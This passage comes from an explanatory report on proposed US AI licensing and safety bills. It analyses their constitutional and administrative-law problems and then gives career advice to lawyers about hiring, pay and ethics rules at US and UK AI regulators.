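The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. The test is lenient, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for failing it since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted 6–3 to uphold a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural and poor customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much telephone companies pay into the fund. The majority thought the statute gave enough guidance because it described which services to support and limited the payments to what was sufficient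 to support them.

The July FRONTIER text should pass easily. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Verifiers must ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. SAFE's power to limit the growth of capabilities is broader, and a challenger would ask how CAISI is supposed to choose the limit. If Congress named the harms the limit must prevent, a court would probably uphold the power.

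A narrower problem in the July text is that the Under Secretary can raise the computation threshold for a frontier model, set at 10^26 operations, but cannot lower it. If better training methods made models below the threshold as dangerous as those above it, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

*Consumers' Research* also dealt with private bodies. A private company calculates how much money the FCC's fund needs, and the challengers argued that this gave it government power. The Court disagreed because the company works under the FCC, which makes the final decision. The July FRONTIER text fits this pattern. A verifier proposes its own testing methods, but the Under Secretary must approve them before granting a license. The verifier can recommend changes to a developer, but the bill contains no fine for a developer that answers on time and rejects the advice. Only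 the Secretary can suspend a model.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill would still let developers decide whether to release dangerous models. To fix this, it would be safer to have the Commerce Department make each decision itself, using the verifier's report, than to give verifiers a veto. If a failing grade from a private firm automatically kept a model off the market under MONITOR, a developer could argue that the firm was exercising government power.

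A body modeled on FINRA would face the same difficulty. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI counterpart would need similar government review before it shut a developer out of the market.

### Who can dismiss the regulator?

Congress has often tried to make regulators independent by letting the President dismiss them only for cause. Since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it cannot give that protection to a single director who runs an agency with broad executive power. The protection had a firmer basis for members of commissions, because a 1935 decision upheld it for the FTC. President Trump tested that decision in March 2025 by dismissing an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court took up whether Congress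 can forbid such dismissals, and let this one take effect while it considered the case.

None of the three bills depends on the answer, because the President can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will. The answer would matter for a separate AI commission, because without protection from dismissal its members would be about as exposed to White House pressure as the Secretary is.

Under the July text, the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The Constitution allows this only for an "inferior officer", someone who works under the direction of a more senior official. The Under Secretary would write major regulations, but the Secretary could supervise that work, so the arrangement is probably valid.

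The July text does limit the President in another respect, by making its emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one in June would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk. An administration could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

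### Fines without a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud. The Seventh Amendment gave him a right to a jury because the case resembled a traditional fraud suit and the fine was meant to punish. Agencies can still decide some matters without a jury, but the Court did not define precisely which ones.

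Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about what this meant for FCC fines on phone companies that had sold customers' location data. The Fifth Circuit threw out a $57 million fine on AT&T. The Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit upheld similar fines on Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that the companies could have refused to pay and had a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute.

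The July FRONTIER text avoids the problem by requiring the Attorney General, or in some cases a state attorney general, to sue for penalties in court. The penalties reach $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A jury can hear those cases, so this part of the bill should survive however courts treat in-house fines. The drawback is that the AI regulator cannot punish anyone unless lawyers in another office agree to bring the case. *Jarkesy* also doesn't block MONITOR's main power, since refusing to approve a model is not a fine.

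### Speech and due process

A government license to publish is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which courts view with great suspicion. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to produce, but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a license to export his encryption program. A trial court treated the source code as speech. The appeals court distinguished source code from object code, which instructs a machine and doesn't communicate with people, but its decision is not binding precedent. Weights look more like object code because people don't read them to learn ideas.

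Whether AI outputs are protected as speech is less certain than Mark and Scher suggest. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared in May 2025 to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech at that stage.

Even if models are speech, a licensing law could survive. According to Mark and Scher, to classify AI research as secret and stop researchers from publishing it, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to be more lenient about restrictions on releasing a model if the law provides good procedures. Those procedures would follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case that requires a quick decision and prompt access to a court. MONITOR would therefore be much more likely to survive if it had a deadline for each approval and criteria based on dangerous capabilities.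 Courts would almost certainly strike down a power to reject models for the opinions in their output.

The emergency powers in the July FRONTIER text are more vulnerable. No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The text makes an exception for claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution, but that may not cover a developer that objects only to how the Secretary used the power. If the Secretary lets the order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it, just as no court ruled on the June letter.

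Willfully violating a provisional order could also be punished by up to ten years in prison. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld convictions under wartime price controls even though the defendants could not dispute the price rules at trial. Those defendants could have challenged the rules earlier in a special court, but a developer under a provisional order would have no such court, so a judge would probably read the exception broadly or let the developer contest the order as a defense.

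Due process is less of a problem. The government must normally give notice and a hearing before it takes away someone's liberty or property, though in an emergency the hearing can come afterward. The July text gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. If the developer applies for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 more days. The Secretary must also disclose the information behind the order and bear the burden of proof.

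Mark and Scher also think the due process risk is small, but they advise lawmakers to state when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. If the law requires approval of every model that meets published criteria, a developer that meets them has a right it can defend at a hearing. Congress could avoid creating that right by giving the Secretary complete discretion. That would be a bad choice, because courts object most to unlimited discretion when a license affects speech.

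### Can a regulator keep up?

Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to be the largest obstacle to licensing. They propose exempting AI licensing from notice-and-comment rulemaking and from White House review, in which the President's budget office examines significant rules before publication. That review alone can take 90 days, and the two exemptions could save most of a year. Hashim and colleagues reported in November that some people fear recursive self-improvement will come as early as the summer of 2027, and if they are right, the time saved would matter.

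But the comment process catches mistakes. A university lab or a small developer can point out that a proposed test measures the wrong thing, and the agency must answer before the rule binds anyone. A judge can later examine that answer, and without it, a developer that thinks a threshold is irrational has much less material for a court challenge.

Skipping White House review would have smaller drawbacks, but it might not save much time either. A Secretary whom the President can dismiss would probably consult the White House before issuing an important AI rule even if the law didn't require it, and an exemption from review would make that consultation less visible.

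The proposal is also broader than necessary. A decision on one company's license is an order, so it does not require notice and comment. The APA already lets agencies skip the process for good cause, although courts interpret that exception narrowly. Congress could let the regulator issue technical rules immediately but have them expire after a year unless it has taken and answered comments. This would save nearly as much time at the start as the proposal and still expose the rules to criticism.

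The July FRONTIER text keeps ordinary rulemaking and gives the Under Secretary 180 days to finish the main rules, which is optimistic for a new office. Developers then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier gets its license before they must hire one. Even if the office meets its deadline, mandatory verification might not begin until 18 months after the law passes. Most of SAFE would also take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, but SAFE's emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately.

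Staffing could be a bigger constraint than procedure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, warns that requiring models to pass government testing before release would be effective only if CAISI can keep up with the releases. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch. That supports SAFE's design, provided Congress funds the evaluators.

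### Is a new regulator a good idea?

Supporters want someone other than the companies to be responsible for safety. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In a September letter, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let the government set mandatory standards and to require independent audits. A single regulator would also know more than the scattered offices that handle AI now. Its staff could compare incidents at rival companies, which no company can do for itself.

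Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, doubts that government rules can keep up. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Private firms may well update their tests faster than a department can, but the July FRONTIER text, which he praised, gives them little of that accountability. It makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it assessed, unless the verifier's willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The Under Secretary can revoke its license, which is a real penalty, but its strength depends on how well the government can judge the verifier's work, so a market of verifiers still needs an expert regulator.

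The most serious argument against a new regulator is that the largest companies might capture it. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed these companies' requests for regulation. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Capture can thus produce rules that are too weak, as well as rules that are too burdensome for competitors. Still, companies lobby Congress and the White House whether or not there is a regulator, and a regulator that must publish its standards and explain its decisions is easier to monitor than the private negotiations of the summer of 2026.

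Another concern is overlap, especially with state laws. Obernolte's July bill dealt with this by overriding state laws on the subjects it covered. The Foundation for American Innovation, which liked the bill, pointed out that states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought an earlier draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping override of state laws. The best argument against the July version came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which objected that the override would start immediately while the private auditing market would take years to develop. Duplicate reports are a smaller problem than a period with no working oversight, so the November revision is an improvement.

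Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, argued in 2023 that burdensome licensing would crush innovation. A large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a new one. The July FRONTIER text addresses this mainly through size limits. The annual audit and compulsory verifier apply only to developers that exceed both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Any developer of a frontier model must still publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. But a lab that had spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would need no verifier, however dangerous its model. Spending alone would be a better test, because a startup that can afford to train at that scale can also afford an audit.

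## What do lawyers do in these bodies, and how are they hired?

Agency lawyers work out what existing law allows and write the rules, letters and agreements that put decisions into effect, but they rarely decide whether the government should regulate AI. In late 2026 the US government has plenty of this legal work, only a small part of which is writing rules, but agencies need special approval to hire.

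### How a testing rule moves through a department

The hypothetical law requires developers to test any "highly capable model, as defined by the Secretary" of Commerce. Suppose the department's engineers want to set the threshold at 10^26 training operations.

Before anyone drafts a rule, a lawyer writes a memo on whether the statute allows it. At Commerce, this lawyer usually works in the office of a bureau's chief counsel, which advises the bureau but belongs to the department's Office of the General Counsel. Under Chevron, the lawyer only had to show that the statute was unclear and the agency's reading reasonable. Now the lawyer has to show that the reading is the best one, or that Congress left the choice to the Secretary. Here the lawyer would point to "as defined by the Secretary" and then work out where that discretion ends, such as whether it covers a company that retrains someone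 else's model with a small amount of extra computation. A careful lawyer also writes out the argument a developer would make in court, and suggests a narrower rule that would survive if the developer won.

The engineers choose the tests, and the lawyer writes them into the rule as duties. The text has to name the tests, the deadline and the records a developer must keep, because a developer can't tell when it has complied with a rule that only says "test thoroughly". The general counsel's regulatory specialists then review the draft, and so does the White House budget office if the rule is significant.

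When the comments arrive, engineers answer the technical ones and the lawyer checks that every significant objection has an answer, backed by evidence in the agency's files. The work is tedious, but a judge normally looks only at the material the agency had when it made its decision, so the lawyer has to find any unanswered comments before the rule is published.

Developers will then ask how the rule applies to them, and the answers can still matter after the people who wrote them have left. The opinions BIS published between 2009 and 2014 on remote use of software became the best evidence against its 2026 letter to Anthropic.

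If a developer releases an untested model, enforcement lawyers demand documents, interview staff and decide whether they can prove a violation. If a developer sues to overturn the rule, the Justice Department defends it, because federal law reserves most of the government's litigation for that department. Commerce lawyers assemble the record, explain the technology and comment on the briefs, but a Justice Department lawyer argues the case and the Solicitor General decides whether to appeal a loss.

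The FTC has more control over its own cases, and the UK divides the work differently:

| Task | Commerce Department | FTC | UK department |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on legal powers | Bureau's chief counsel | Office of the General Counsel | Departmental legal advisers |
| Drafting binding text | Bureau staff and counsel | Bureau staff and General Counsel | Legal advisers for regulations, Parliamentary Counsel for bills |
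| Defending a rule in court | Justice Department | Usually the FTC itself | Government litigators, with outside barristers |

### What the work mostly is today

Few lawyers at these bodies are writing a rule like that one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a House panel in May 2025 that the agency had shifted its priorities "away from rulemaking", as Godoy reported for Reuters. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* describes the agency as primarily a law enforcement agency. An FTC lawyer with an AI case might compel a company to produce its test results, have an expert check an advertised accuracy rate and negotiate a consent order. The commission can itself ask a court for an injunction. To seek civil penalties, it must first offer the case to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to take it.

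At BIS, licensing officers and policy analysts work with the Defense, State and Energy departments to decide most export applications. Lawyers handle the difficult questions, such as whether remote access is an export or what BIS can require in an is-informed letter. They also bring civil cases before an administrative law judge, while criminal cases go to the Justice Department. Because most of the APA does not apply to export controls, a BIS lawyer can help put a restriction into force in days, without first answering public comments. The lawyer's private advice matters more as a result, since it may be the only legal scrutiny the restriction gets.

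CAISI and AISI need lawyers mainly to negotiate agreements with developers on who may see an unreleased model, how testers protect the developer's secrets, and whether the government can publish what it finds. Neither body can compel a developer to sign, so its lawyers have to find terms that the company will accept and that still make the tests worth doing.

### Getting hired in the United States

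Federal agencies hire lawyers outside the competitive service, the part of the civil service with standard examinations and rankings. A notice in the Federal Register (2009) lists attorneys and law clerk trainees under Schedule A, a category of exceptions to competitive hiring. An agency can therefore advertise a legal post and choose among the applicants largely by its own methods. It normally asks for a law degree, membership of a state bar and US citizenship. Posts that involve classified information, which are common in export control, also require a security clearance.

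New graduates have traditionally entered through honors programs, the best known of which is the Justice Department's. Many applicants first clerk for a judge, and a clerkship on the D.C. Circuit is especially relevant because that court hears many challenges to agency rules. Lawyers with several years in regulatory litigation, export controls or privacy can apply directly for more senior posts. Fellowships also bring in lawyers, though President Trump ended the largest general one, the Presidential Management Fellows program, in February 2025. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements, but it is addressed to AI experts. A lawyer would more likely advise CAISI from the chief counsel's office.

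All these routes are narrower than they were in 2024. The administration froze hiring in January 2025, then replaced the freeze that October with the White House order *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (2025), which has no end date. Each agency must have a committee that approves every vacancy it fills. FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Changes* reports that political appointees make up these committees and that limited exceptions cover jobs tied to national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. *Guidance on Executive Order 14356 Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, adds that agency leaders should take part in selecting candidates. The national security exception might make an export control post easier to fill than one in consumer protection.

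The federal government says it wants to hire young people, but its August 2026 guidance concentrates on technologists, so it is weak evidence that a law graduate's chances have improved. That month, OPM set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse (2026), *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). In November, despite the recent cuts, OPM director Scott Kupor pitched government jobs to students at Texas Christian University (Newhouse (2026), *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*).

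### Getting hired in the United Kingdom

Most lawyers who advise British ministers work for the Government Legal Department, which places teams of legal advisers in other departments. The team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advises AISI, and its members may move to another department after a few years. The Government Legal Department hires qualified solicitors, barristers and chartered legal executives, and the government also trains new lawyers through its own scheme. British, Irish and many Commonwealth citizens can apply, although some posts are reserved for UK nationals. Most posts related to AISI's work require security clearance.

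AISI also has policy posts, which need no legal qualification. A lawyer in one of these posts might negotiate with developers or prepare options for legislation, but would leave formal legal advice to the department's advisers. Someone who wants to work on frontier AI every day is probably better off in a policy post. The legal team offers better training in public law, because its lawyers draft regulations and prepare for judicial review on many subjects.

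### Staff cuts and job security

The FTC had about 1,315 employees at the start of 2025. Godoy reported that 94 had left by that May, and that Ferguson thought 1,100 would be enough. Congress then funded 1,100 full-time posts for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). The FTC has since asked for 1,183. In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he needed the money partly to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. The privacy and identity protection staff, whose work is closer to AI, would stay at 71 employees.

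NIST lost 17% of its staff in 2025, while the federal civilian workforce lost about 10%, according to Zhang's calculations from OPM data in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026). Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people and had 289 left, an official said in CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). CAISI is small and its leadership unstable. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million, and Axios reported in July 2026 that its director, Chris Fall, was resigning after three months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that establishing CAISI by statute would give it stability, which might attract more talent. Newer staffing figures may be harder to get because OPM took two public workforce dashboards offline around the start of December,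 according to Heckman's *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website* (2026).

Those who stay may also be easier to dismiss. In June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 career employees into Schedule Policy/Career, a category for posts that influence policy. They can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). OPM says the category makes poor performers accountable and that its rule prohibits loyalty tests, but the largest federal employees' union expects political firings.

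The appendix to the White House's order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), lists the affected posts. It covers export policy analysts and their supervisors at BIS and several policy advisers at NIST, but no attorneys at either agency. The only Commerce lawyers on the list work at the patent office and the Economic Development Administration. Outside Commerce, it covers many more lawyers, including supervising attorneys under nearly a hundred job descriptions at the FCC. Bednar (2026) notes in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* that 97% of the transferred posts are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, so a junior lawyer is unlikely to be in one yet.

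Bednar, a law professor who opposes the policy, thinks the administration began with senior posts to improve its position in court and will add others later. This is a guess about motives, but the rules do allow more posts to be added. OPM first estimated that 50,000 employees would be moved. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*, the February 2026 rule says it does not target attorneys, yet OPM counts drafting or editing policy documents as policy work. The Department of Defense's *Identification of Positions for Placement in Schedule Policy and Career* (2025) lists drafting regulations and supervising attorneys among its criteria. The June order tells agency heads to propose more posts, including Schedule A posts, where they find that the work involves making or advocating policy. By August agencies had begun advertising some vacancies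 as Schedule Policy/Career (Wagner (2026), in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*), so an applicant should check the advertisement for that label.

Defense One (2026) reports that whistleblower complaints from employees in the new category go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. A lawyer who works for the general counsel could therefore have to complain to their own boss. OPM (2026) says that retaliation is still banned, but the employing agency enforces the ban. Several unions and advocacy groups have challenged the policy in court.

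Even outside this category, a new federal attorney without veterans' preference normally cannot appeal a dismissal to the board during the first two years. In Britain, civil servants can bring ordinary unfair dismissal claims. The qualifying period for these claims is due to fall from two years to six months in January 2027.

### Pay

A law graduate who joins a federal agency in Washington typically starts at about $85,000, and pay on the main scale is capped a little below $200,000. Large law firms were paying first-year associates $225,000 in 2025, more than the head of an agency's legal team might earn after twenty years.

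The available pay comparisons with AI companies cover researchers, not lawyers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that new PhDs at these companies frequently receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers at least five times. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales higher, at around $250,000, but still calls it a fraction of what industry pays. Company lawyers generally earn less than star researchers, so these multiples would exaggerate the gap for lawyers. AISI has narrowed the gap for technical staff, advertising posts at up to £145,000, but UK government lawyers are on ordinary civil service pay.

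### Shares, and jobs with developers

18 U.S.C. 208 makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that will directly and predictably affect their own or a spouse's financial interests. The law covers both individual cases and rules aimed at a particular industry, such as a testing rule for frontier developers. Holdings in listed companies are exempt up to $15,000 for a case about a specific company. For a rule, the limit is $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them combined. A lawyer with $40,000 of Alphabet shares would therefore have to sell some, obtain a waiver or not work on the testing rule. The exemption does not cover shares in a private company, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who leaves an AI startup with equity.

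The same statute applies once an employee starts negotiating for a job. A BIS lawyer who is discussing a position with OpenAI has to stop working on matters that affect OpenAI.

18 U.S.C. 207 permanently bars former government employees from representing anyone else before the government on a specific case in which they took a substantial part. If the case was only pending under their responsibility during their last year, the bar lasts two years. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department for one year, or two years for the most senior, such as Cabinet secretaries. A lawyer who worked on the June letter could never represent Anthropic before the government about that letter. But a general rule does not count as a specific case, so a lawyer who drafted a testing rule could join a developer and argue about the rule's meaning soon afterward. This is a large gap, because that lawyer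 knows where the rule is weak. Legal ethics rules also require lawyers to protect confidential government information, but they too mostly exempt rulemaking.

Britain relies more on employment terms than on criminal law. Civil servants must declare relevant interests, and their department can move them to other work or tell them to sell shares. Under the Business Appointment Rules, some need approval to take a new job for up to two years after leaving, and the department can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Junior staff usually need approval only if the new job is connected to their official work, for example if they leave AISI for a developer it tests.

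### Join now, or work elsewhere first?

The main argument for joining is that very few people write the important documents. A handful of lawyers can decide whether a threshold is based on a model's abilities or on computation, and so whether the threshold survives in court. Career advisers such as the nonprofit 80,000 Hours recommend government work on AI partly for reasons like this. Their advice is informed opinion, as no published study appears to measure how much an individual agency lawyer changes AI policy, or whether the next candidate would have done the job equally well.

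In Goodwin and Holm's count of court decisions, agencies won far more often when the court thought the statute gave them discretion. Legal drafting therefore probably matters a great deal, but the wording of the statute matters most. A lawyer on a congressional committee writing one of the AI bills may have more influence in 2026 than a lawyer at the FTC, which has largely stopped making rules.

Working elsewhere first also has practical advantages. In a clerkship or a few years of regulatory litigation, lawyers learn how judges scrutinize agency rules, a skill that remains useful if an agency shrinks. At an AI company, they learn how developers build and test models, but owning company equity can delay a move into government, and former employees may have to stay out of the company's cases for a year or more.

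Waiting also has risks. The rulemaking deadline in the July FRONTIER text would leave a new office too little time to train people who have never written a rule. If recursive self-improvement comes as early as some fear, a lawyer who plans to prepare for five years will arrive after the important decisions have been made. While hiring is this restricted, a clerkship or litigation job still looks like the better start for most new graduates. But a lawyer who already has an offer to work on AI at BIS or AISI should probably take it, because few jobs elsewhere teach how a government restricts or tests a frontier model.
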